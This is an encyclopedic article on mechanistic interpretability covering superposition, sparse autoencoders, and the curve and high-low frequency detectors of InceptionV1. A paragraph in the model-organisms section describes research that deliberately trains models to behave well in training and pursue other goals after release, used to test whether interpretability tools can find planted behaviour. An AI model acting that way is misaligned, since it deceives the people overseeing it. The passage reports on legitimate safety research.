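# Reference Neurons and Circuits in Neural Network Interpretability

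## What reference neurons and circuits are, and what they are for

A reference neuron is a single unit of a named neural network that researchers have described and tested well enough for others to use as a starting point. A reference circuit is a set of units and the connections between them, studied to the same standard. Both come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a trained network computes by examining its parts. The field exists because nobody designs those parts. Developers choose a training process, which sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve some other practical goal.

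No large network meets that standard, but researchers understand a modest number of parts fairly well. They reuse these parts to check whether a new tool finds what it should, to look for the same thing in another model, or to explain the next part along.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The output is the neuron's activation. Activity in one neuron raises the sum in a neuron of the next layer if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

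Much of the early work used InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Distill, the online journal that hosted the work, put the model at around 10,000 neurons and judged that a group of people could examine them one by one. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which the same small grid of weights (five by five, for instance) slides across the whole image. "A neuron" in this literature therefore usually means one detector working at every position. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) described how the detectors progress over the layers from edges to textures, patterns, and then parts of objects.

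A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the fact that a text is in French. In the simplest case, one neuron represents one feature. More generally, a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations, where each neuron's activation is one coordinate. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, and a single neuron is the special case where the mixture contains only that neuron. The classic example comes from the vectors that language models use for words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The definition of "feature" is less settled than this suggests, though. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tried three working definitions and leaned towards one without committing to it.

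Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, unit 55 of the layer mixed4e, shows why the one-neuron, one-feature picture fails. To see what a neuron responds to, researchers can start from an image of random noise and adjust it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) added a term that forces several such images to differ from one another, and for 4e:55 the results showed cats, foxes and cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) listed what the neuron responds to as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They also ruled out the possibility that it detects something cats and cars have in common, because the images contain eyes, whiskers and furry legs, and separately shiny car fronts.

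Neurons like this are polysemantic, which makes the weights between them hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. The problem is worse in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

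The leading explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over several of them. Olah and colleagues found what looks like a case of it in InceptionV1. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars, using wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across a number of neurons that mostly respond to dogs, instead of having a clean neuron of its own. Superposition is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for far more than *n* directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, though only *n* that are exactly so. Features stored this way interfere with one another slightly, but the interference does little harm if they seldom occur together.

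Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced the effect in a tiny network. The network compresses a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then tries to rebuild the original as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. When it had two dimensions to hold five features that were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. It stored more features when they were rare, with some interference.

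Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks that allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Their worked example has a single on-off neuron and four equally likely features, A to D, each predicting a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, about 0.7.

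### Transformers, and the tools for testing a part

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector, and updates that vector layer by layer. The running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds two terms to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. The other parts of the model read from it and add their results back in, while the stream itself does no processing. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and which token it reads from is separable from what it copies. The MLP block processes each position separately and holds the model's neurons, typically four for each dimension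 of the residual stream.

Here, "neuron" means a single unit in an MLP block. A non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what an individual neuron means. The residual stream is different because rotating it, together with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no reason to expect its individual coordinates to mean anything. MLP neurons can still be hard to interpret. The 2021 work left MLP blocks out of most of its analysis because the researchers had had much less success with them, and several of the best-known circuits in language models consist mainly of attention heads.

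Observing which inputs activate a part of a network shows only a correlation. To find out what the part does, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes the part's contribution, but the result can depend on how this is done. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so any damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the part. Substituting the part's average activation is less disruptive but can cause the same problem. If the real activations lie on a circle, for example, their average is at the centre, where no real activation falls. Using the part's activation from another ordinary input avoids this.

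Activation patching makes such borrowing systematic. Suppose a model completes "The capital city of France is" with "Paris" and the same sentence about Italy with "Rome". A researcher reruns the French prompt but gives one component the activation it had on the Italian prompt. If "Paris" becomes less likely relative to "Rome", the component matters to the answer. The reverse swap, a French activation in the Italian run, tests whether the component is enough to restore "Paris". Sharkey and colleagues noted that the method picks out only what differs between the two prompts. Both answers are cities, so the method will miss whatever part of the model determines that the answer should be a city.

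Neither tool helps much if the part under test has five meanings. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get cleaner parts. An autoencoder of this kind is a small added network that rewrites a layer's activations **x** as a sum

**x** ≈ **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

in which each **d** is the direction of one feature, each *f* says how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. Training rewards it for reproducing **x** accurately and penalises it for large or numerous *f*s, so only a few features are active on any one input. In their main example Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, most of them easier to interpret than the neurons were.

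Autoencoders reproduce a model's activations imperfectly. Sharkey and colleagues cited an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features also depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. Unlike neurons, they are defined by an autoencoder as well as the model, so anyone who wants to reuse them needs both.

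### The three claims of *Zoom In*

*Zoom In* set the programme for this line of work with three claims that it called speculative. It followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Schwann's third claim was badly wrong, but *Zoom In* treats a strong position as worth stating despite the risk of error.

The first claim in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" is that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that people can study them rigorously. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study just as rigorously. A circuit in this sense is a set of features and the weighted connections between them. In one example, which spans four layers of InceptionV1, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads and inhibit each other, and later neurons combine the two.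 Transformer researchers have since broadened the term, as Rai and colleagues recorded, so that a circuit's nodes may be whole attention heads or MLP blocks.

The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This claim had the least evidence, which the authors called anecdotal. They had seen a couple of simple features, including curve detectors, in several vision networks with different architectures. For the first two claims, they could at least draw on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons.

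Yet the third claim, universality, determines how useful a reference point is. Olah and colleagues asked whether anyone would study cells in general if every species had cells with entirely different organelles, or whether biologists would study only the cells of a few important species. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it to interpret every new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". The question matters more for language models because much of the detailed work there concerns toy or small models. Unless those findings carry over, every large model needs its own investigation, task by task.

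In that second world, a reference neuron would still be useful for testing tools on the model it came from, but not as a guide to other models. A new method that misses a well-established neuron in InceptionV1 has a problem regardless of what happens in other networks. Olah and colleagues also allowed for worlds in between, where only some lessons transfer, and later comparisons between models are mostly evidence about how large that share is.

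### Model organisms

Biologists faced a similar problem and chose to study a few species in great depth, such as *E. coli*, fruit flies, mice and macaques. They apply the tools and hypotheses they develop on these species to other organisms. In 2020, OpenAI borrowed the term "model organisms" for the vision networks in Microscope, its public catalogue of neuron images. Sharkey and colleagues made a fuller case for having many people study the same network. Researchers can then check their results against earlier work and reuse the tools and background knowledge from previous experiments.

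Their ideal organism is open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems. Its training process is replicable, with open training data, and it has several copies trained from different random seeds. Replicable training and multiple copies cost the most and bear directly on universality. With only one copy of a network, researchers can't tell whether a neuron reflects the task or an accident of that training run.

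The paper found no agreement on which network should serve as the field's model organism, as the fruit fly does in biology. Researchers had mostly used models that meet only some of the criteria, such as GPT-2 or a small transformer that only does modular addition. The paper also warned that the choice can mislead the field. Methods that work on a toy network may fail on the large models whose safety people worry about, and a researcher can learn many true things about a convenient network without producing anything of practical use.

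In AI safety, "model organism" now has a second meaning, often a model that someone has deliberately trained to misbehave. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post from researchers at Anthropic, proposed building "in vitro" examples of dangerous failures, such as a model that behaves well in training and pursues other goals after release, to study their causes and try out remedies. Interpretability researchers use such models to test whether a tool can find a behaviour they know was planted. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argued that the altered model should also keep its general abilities and produce natural-looking outputs and activations. They examined 80 models from one public collection. On a measure of how hard it is to tell the altered model's written reasoning from the original's, these models scored 46.7% of the original's level, and retraining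 them by a different method recovered much of the loss. In a second collection, of only 19 models, one common tool was better at exposing the planted behaviour in the models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

The neurons and circuits in the coming cases formed in ordinary training, and researchers had to work out the explanation afterwards. "Model organism" is therefore used here in its older, biological sense, rather than for a model with a planted behaviour whose explanation is known from the start.

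### What makes a finding usable

A finding is usable as a reference when it has an exact address in a public model, a stated function, evidence that others can check, and known limits. For example, OpenAI's announcement of Microscope gives both an address and a function for InceptionV1 4c:447, a car detector built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). Anyone can look up those three units. "The car neuron in Inception" would be too vague, if only because there are five versions of InceptionV1, according to the announcement.

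The stated function has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. "Responds to vehicles" is too vague to predict much from, while "combines wheels below with windows above" implies that an upside-down car should excite the neuron less and that cutting the connection from the wheel detector should weaken the neuron's response.

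A gallery of the inputs that excite a neuron most is not enough evidence of what the neuron represents, though nearly everyone starts there. Sharkey and colleagues described a study of the language model BERT in which people assigned dramatically different meanings to the same direction depending on which dataset the example sentences came from. They complained more broadly that the field habitually treated hypotheses as conclusions. A second line of evidence, preferably from an intervention such as ablation or patching, guards against this, and if the model is public, other people can repeat the test.

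Limits include untested inputs and cases where the description fails. A neuron with such limits can still serve as a reference. Neuron 4e:55 is useless for detecting any one thing, but its address is exact, the list of things it responds to is short, and anyone can regenerate the images. Bricken and colleagues still used it in 2023 to explain why they had stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis.

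## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Curve detectors are probably the most closely studied neurons in InceptionV1. The main family has ten neurons in layer mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and most strongly to curves that face a particular direction. As a curve turns away from that orientation, the neuron's response fades and another member of the family starts to fire. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the response. The detectors formed while InceptionV1 was being trained to classify images, although nothing in that training directly rewarded curve detection.

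A team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah chose these neurons because researchers disagreed about what neurons in vision networks detect. Some had reported neurons that detect eyes, heads or cars, while others suspected that such neurons really track textures, or patterns that no person could name. Nearly everyone accepted that the first layer of a vision network contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle, and curves are only slightly more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the detectors are close enough to the input that the team could trace every connection back to the pixels. The task is still far from trivial, since finding curves in ordinary photographs is arguably an unsolved problem in classical computer vision. The team hoped that if the work failed to persuade the sceptics, it would at least clarify exactly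 where the two sides disagreed.

The team separated four meanings of "this neuron detects curves": curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them; it responds to many kinds of curves; it has no important second function; and the family of neurons as a whole covers every orientation. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that are not specific to curves, and each supports some of these claims better than others.

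### Feature visualisation and its critics

The first argument comes from feature visualisation, which optimises an image to excite a neuron. For curve detectors it reliably produces curves, even with the variant used on neuron 4e:55, which forces the images to differ from one another. Olah and colleagues took this as evidence of a causal link, because everything in the finished image is there to make the neuron fire more. Photographs don't provide the same evidence, because the curves in them belong to objects such as clocks, wheels and bowls, and other parts of those objects could be exciting the neuron.

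The images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the team called combing. They saw it in curve detectors from many models but did not clearly favour any one explanation. The possibilities included the spokes of wheels, the markings on clock faces and a side effect of the way the network builds the detectors.

An optimised image shows only the top of a neuron's range. The team recognised that a neuron might also respond weakly to something quite different, and later critics gave this point much more weight. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues that a feature visualisation approximates the maximum of a function, and that the location of a maximum reveals little about the function elsewhere. Suppose someone knows the images that excite a unit most and least, and wants to predict its response to a new image. Guessing the midpoint of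 the range will be wrong by at most half the range. The paper proves that, without strong further knowledge of the unit, no method of predicting from the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit, there is another possible unit with the same two images for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range.

They also built a network that exploits the gap. They took two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts, and trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the artificial images that feature visualisation produces. The classifier was right 99.49% of the time. They then built a six-unit circuit that uses the classifier as a switch, so that the output unit copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is artificial. The output unit's feature visualisation therefore shows a donut, although the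 unit does not respond to donuts in photographs. When they scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The curve study used an unmodified network, so a test on the ordinary InceptionV1 matters more here. Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's activations for photographs of a class with its activations for the feature visualisation of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat visualisation were about as unlike those for cat photographs as the activations for airplane or pizza photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third. The visualisation evidently activates the final unit through a different path than cat photographs do.

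Geirhos and colleagues ran that test on units in the last layer. A curve detector has far fewer layers beneath it, so there are fewer alternative routes for activating it, but they did not run the comparison on layer 3b. They recommended using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always together with other methods, including the use of real images.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether feature visualisations help people predict what excites a unit of InceptionV1. Each of 323 online participants saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and had to pick the copy that would excite a given unit more. Random guessing would be right half the time. People who had seen the unit's feature visualisations chose correctly 68% of the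 time, against 60% for people who had seen no reference images. People who had instead seen photographs that strongly excite the unit did about as well, at 66% to 67% across the variants tested. Two of the researchers also took the test and did somewhat better with photographs (73%) than with visualisations (69%).

The experiment tested units from the network's 3×3 and pooling branches, while the curve detectors are mostly in the 5×5 branch, so it did not measure how well people interpret a picture of a curve. It still weakens the general assumption that synthetic images give viewers causal insight that photographs lack. Feature visualisation is a good reason to suspect that these units detect curves, but most of the evidence has to come from the other six arguments.

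### Photographs, drawings and rotations

The second argument uses dataset examples, the ImageNet photographs that excite a neuron. Looking only at the top few would repeat the weakness of feature visualisation, so the team sampled across the whole range of activations. Some of this work had to be done by hand, and the team did that part for only one neuron, 3b:379.

Before the ReLU, 3b:379 has an average value of about −200. The value is above zero, so the neuron fires, in about 11% of cases. The photographs that excite it most contain curves much like the one in its feature visualisation. Imperfect curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned, excite it less. Values near zero before the ReLU come mostly from straight lines or images without curves. The most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the neuron's orientation, which suppress it more than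 images without curves do.

Many of the images that activated 3b:379 most strongly showed clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, the team calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer, 3a, contributed to the response by multiplying its activation by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. A feature visualisation of those contributions, laid over the photograph, highlighted the curves.

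Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The team had drawn a fixed number at random from each band of activation, and Cammarata sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated images. The labels separated fairly cleanly by activation. Cammarata labelled some images that activated the neuron as unrelated, but the contribution pictures revealed subtle curves in many of these. After hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell faint curves from illusions. The team concluded that in such cases the neuron was a better curve detector than a person. This conclusion calls for some caution because the contribution pictures come from neurons in 3a that themselves respond to lines and curves, so a picture may look curved even when the photograph contains no real curve.

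3b:379's score as a curve detector depends on the measure used. Strong activations are so rare that they are invisible on a plot of raw frequency. By raw count, most images labelled as curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team attributed this at least partly to labelling errors, because weak activations are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more supposed curves than all the strong activations combined. For the same reason, they did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual summary of a detector's mistakes.

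They preferred to weight each level of activation by its size:

contribution to expected value = activation × probability of that activation

Weighting activations by their size makes an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand images count as much as an activation of 50 that occurs once in a hundred. This makes sense because later neurons receive the activation multiplied by a weight, not a count of how often the neuron fired. The weighting may even understate the effect of strong activations, since some later steps of the network keep only the highest value in a neighbourhood. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of what 3b:379 passes on. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That may be right, but the remaining 45% is a large share, and the claim that the neuron has no important second function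 depends more on this explanation than on the 55% figure.

Clear curves are also uncommon in photographs, and nobody has recorded their radius or orientation. For the third argument, the team therefore drew their own curves, as neuroscientists do when they test cells in the visual cortex. The best of these simple drawings raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference.

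Curve detectors respond partially to straight edges at the right angle, so they might respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. To test this, the team drew sharp corners and rounded them off in stages. The neurons responded most strongly to corners when the corner most resembled the neuron's curve, and the response rose at each stage of rounding.

The same drawings showed that the detectors are fragile. On a plot of response against orientation and curvature, the region of strong response broke up into thin strands, and barely perceptible changes in a drawing moved the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same fragility in other families, as early as the Gabor filters of the network's second layer, and suspected that changes to individual pixels would disrupt responses even more. A description such as "fires for curves at this orientation" is therefore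 reliable over many images but can fail on any one of them.

Synthetic stimuli can mislead because they only cover shapes that somebody thinks to draw. For example, when tested on drawn curves, neuron 4a:406, one layer further on, looks like a detector for upward-facing curves with some odd behaviour at two other angles. But the photographs that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the team decided it was better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

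For the fourth argument, joint tuning, the team rotated photographs that excite one curve detector. As a photograph turns, the first neuron gradually stops firing and the next one starts, each with a bump-shaped response around its own orientation. This shows that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. If one responded to the rims of clocks and another to the bottoms of bowls, a rotated clock would not excite the second. The test can't establish what the neurons all detect, though, and it doesn't guarantee that they cover all orientations evenly. When the team plotted the responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They noted that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations and help to fill the gaps.

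### The circuit and its handwritten copy

The remaining arguments concern the weights. InceptionV1 has curve detectors of some kind in four consecutive layers, and those in 3b get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in 3a. The simpler detectors also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, a flaw that the team called an echo and that is gone by 3b.

A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early detector to a 3b neuron that responds to an arch, the top of a circle, with one weight for each relative position in the image. For the early detector that also responds to arches, the positive weights form an arch across the grid, with small negative or near-zero weights around them. A large arch in a photograph excites early detectors at many points along its length, and each adds to the 3b neuron's sum. An early detector for the opposite shape, a bowl, has negative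 weights along the same arc, so a bowl in that place lowers the sum. This inhibition would also cancel the echoes. An early detector for a slightly rotated arch often has its largest weights on the side of the arch it matches better.

The neighbouring 3b neuron, which responds to a tilted arch, has nearly the same weights, but rotated. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020), an article in the same series, covers this pattern. Because of this symmetry, anyone who understands one of these circuits can get the others by rotating it, which cuts the amount to explain roughly fiftyfold.

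The fifth argument is that a method for detecting curves can be read off the weights. Unlike the earlier arguments, it bears on untested images, and Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves makes the neurons fire. But they also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. The grids are also a simplification. The network first reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution and then applies a 5×5 one, and the team multiplied the two together, ignoring a ReLU between them.

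The team's sixth argument is that the curve detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces in the next layer, with weights arranged as one would expect. Consistent with this, Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found complex geometric shapes concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed4a, where the original team had seen neurons for three-dimensional geometry. A circle detector's use of the signal is good evidence that the network treats it as a curve, but the curve detector could still occasionally respond to something else without disrupting the circle detector.

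For the seventh and most unusual argument, the team wrote a curve detector themselves. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described it as a "clean room" reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. One member of the team chose the values from an understanding of the method, without consulting the network's own weights. Gabor filters feed short, rough line detectors, which feed detectors for proper lines and early curves, which in turn feed the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the artificial neurons with the natural ones on drawn curves and found that they approximated them across a range of radii and orientations.

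A working copy proves that the described method is sufficient to detect curves, and it is hard to build one from a vague or mistaken idea. But it can't prove that InceptionV1 does nothing else, and the copy was less robust than the original to variations in colour and texture, so the team's account left out something in the original. Some of the unexplained small weights may well explain this difference in robustness.

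None of the seven arguments involves switching off the curve detectors and measuring the effect on classification. In his talk, Olah reported such a test for a different circuit, in which removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. For curves, the evidence about what the neurons detect is much stronger than the evidence about how much the network's classifications depend on them.

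The team expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. They said that the neurons' main function had been clear at first glance, that the months went into details, and that most neurons would not need the same treatment. The time spent would otherwise be discouraging for a network of about 10,000 neurons, let alone a modern one. In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's neurons "quite well", though clearly less thoroughly than the ten curve detectors.

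Distill announced three articles on the curve project, covering behaviour, the circuit and a comparison between models. The third did not appear in the series, whose contents page lists only the first two among its nine articles. That leaves the anecdotal evidence in *Zoom In*, which shows pictures of similar detectors from AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used drawn curves and the same circular plots to identify curve detectors in vision transformers, a very different type of network.

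### The missing curve detectors

The gaps in the family remained until sparse autoencoders became available. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained them on the network's first five layers. For layer 3b, Gorton used the neurons of the 5×5 branch, with eight features per neuron. Gorton showed the features the same kind of drawn curves the OpenAI team used on neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves at orientations where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps.

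Gorton also decomposed one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each of its two curves and a third that responded to both. To test whether the third feature was real, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on activity. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This suggests that the first autoencoder had failed to fully separate the two curves, and that 3b:359 is a case of superposition, with two curve features sharing a neuron.

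The study needed a version of InceptionV1 that matched the original. Gorton compared a popular version, rewritten for different software, with the original and found small discrepancies in one type of layer that significantly changed the model's behaviour. Anyone who tested a claim about 3b:379 on the uncorrected version would have been testing a slightly different neuron.

Gorton called the paper a "very early report", a set of examples rather than a systematic survey. The examples still change what it can mean to call the curve detector family "complete". The original team counted neurons, and its claim that the family spans all orientations was roughly true, with gaps that the team itself had published. The family has more than ten members when counted by features, and examining neurons one at a time will miss the features that are spread over several neurons. A circuit diagram with ten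 curve detectors in 3b likewise omits whatever passes through the others. The autoencoder's list of features isn't final either, because it depends on how many features the autoencoder may use and how heavily training penalises activity. An autoencoder trained only on the 5×5 branch will also miss curve features stored elsewhere in the layer.

None of this contradicts what the team measured for 3b:379. Gorton picked curve detectors because earlier researchers had described them well, which made them a natural place to see how an autoencoder behaves. The autoencoder recovered the known curve detectors, which made the new ones it found more credible.

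In a second study, *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a related tool on the same layer, using rotated and reflected versions of each input. The tool automatically sorted features into families, including ones that earlier researchers had identified by hand. It separated curves from lines by their symmetry, since a line looks the same after half a turn but a curve only after a full turn.

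### One curve feature or many

If more features keep turning up between the known orientations, the family may not consist of separate detectors. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argued in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that the neurons and the autoencoder features are fragments of a single continuous object.

Orientation varies continuously and returns to its starting point after a full turn, so the activations it produces lie along a closed loop. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction, so it can only represent the loop with many features, each covering a short stretch. On this view, there are many curve features because of how the autoencoder represents the loop. Fel and colleagues replaced single directions with blocks, which are small groups of directions that activate together. The overall size of a block's activity shows how strongly the feature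 is present, and the position within the block shows which version is present. When they trained this kind of autoencoder on InceptionV1, one block stayed active for curves at every orientation and reconstructed the whole loop.

Fel and colleagues had given the block 16 dimensions, far more than a simple circle needs. As a drawn curve makes one full turn, part of the block's activity goes through one cycle (59% of the variation), part through two (18%) and part through three (12%). Such a breakdown can produce spurious cycles from noise, so they also fed the block an artificial signal with only the single cycle plus a matching amount of noise. The two-cycle and three-cycle parts then accounted for about 0.04% of the variation each.

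The control rules out noise, but it does not show that the ten neurons are the wrong description. Neurons with narrow, bump-shaped responses would also produce two-cycle and three-cycle parts, because a narrow bump is not a pure wave. The two accounts are compatible, and the block is mainly a shorter way to state what the neurons do together. It also explains why neither neurons nor autoencoders have produced an agreed number of curve detectors, because a finer set of directions can always divide the same loop into more pieces. On this account, 3b:379 still responds to the curves the OpenAI team reported, and its place in the family is a position on the loop.

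## High-low frequency detectors and the search for them in the mouse brain

High-low frequency detectors were a surprise, unlike curve detectors, which resemble cells that neuroscientists had already found in animals. They are a family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer just before the one containing the main curve detectors. Each responds when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth or coarse. Spatial frequency measures how often a pattern repeats over a given distance, so a hummingbird's feathers have a high frequency and the blurred foliage behind it has a low one.

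Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) came across this family of neurons while working through the early layers of InceptionV1, and wrote in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* that they would not have expected such a feature beforehand. Olah and colleagues were also confused by the neurons at first, but later called them simple and elegant. The surprise matters because people often worry that interpretability researchers can only recognise features they already have in mind.

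In hindsight, the feature is clearly useful for finding where objects end. A camera focused on a nearby object blurs the background, so fine detail often stops at the object's edge. This cue still works when the object and background have the same colour and brightness, which would make the edge hard for an ordinary edge detector to find. The photographs that most excite neuron 3a:136 include the lattice of a microphone and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, both in front of blurred backgrounds. But they also include the text of a watermark, and the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, where the frequency changes although no object ends. Schubert and colleagues therefore kept these neurons separate from boundary detectors.

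The researchers tested the high-low frequency detectors with mostly the same methods as the curve detectors. They drew images with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full circle. Feature visualisations showed the same contrast even when the researchers forced the visualisations to differ from one another, which they took as a sign that nothing else activates the neurons. This last argument is open to the objections Geirhos and colleagues raised against feature visualisation, but the evidence from the drawn images and the weights is not.

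### How the network builds and uses them

The weights mostly support the view that the network builds these detectors from neurons with no preferred direction and creates one by the way it arranges them in space. It could instead have used earlier neurons that already respond to a change of texture in a particular direction. The strongest connections from the previous layer, conv2d2, come from two groups of neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse. The same two groups feed every detector in the family, and only their spatial arrangement differs between detectors.

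To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method that approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns. It produced two mixtures of earlier neurons, and a map of where each mixture excites or inhibits a given detector. On test images with only one frequency, one mixture responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, mostly regardless of the angle. The sum that reaches a detector is then roughly

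sum over positions *p* of *s*(*p*) × [HF(*p*) − LF(*p*)]

where HF and LF are the responses of the fine and coarse mixtures, and *s* is positive on the side where the detector responds to fine detail and negative on the other. An evenly textured surface cancels out, because it subtracts on one side what it adds on the other. Rotating the map *s* gives another member of the family.

The formula simplifies what the network does. The fine mixture also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, and at least one contributing neuron, conv2d2:181, already detects a contrast between textures, although its weights suggest that the detector uses it only as a source of high-frequency signal. As in the curve circuit, the signal passes through a bottleneck of a few channels between these two layers. The bottleneck resembles the factorisation and may have helped to produce such a clean result, but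 it can't be the whole explanation, because Schubert and colleagues found similar pairs of mixtures in other networks that lack it.

The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries. When the team ranked the layer's neurons by the strength of their connections to the whole family of detectors, eight of the top twenty took part in some kind of boundary detection. Neuron 3b:345, for example, detects vertical boundaries by combining changes in frequency with edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Fine detail on the left excites it about as much as fine detail on the right, which makes sense because either side of a boundary can be in focus. Some weights are negative and lower a neuron's response if the frequency changes where the object should be continuous.

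Schubert and colleagues inferred these uses from the weights. They did not report testing how much worse the boundary detectors became with the family switched off, so the size of its contribution is uncertain.

### A candidate for discovery in biology

If separate artificial networks form the same features, animals might form them too. Most of the features known to occur in both, including Gabor filters and curve detectors, had been found in animals first, so finding them in InceptionV1 confirmed an existing idea. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suggested a harder test, in which researchers would find a feature in artificial networks that biologists did not know about, and biologists would then find it in animals. They said this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate.

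A brain and a large network contain so many cells or units that anyone who searches both for a similar pair will probably find one, and can choose afterwards which similarities count. Naming the feature in advance removes some of that freedom, though how much depends on how precise the prediction is.

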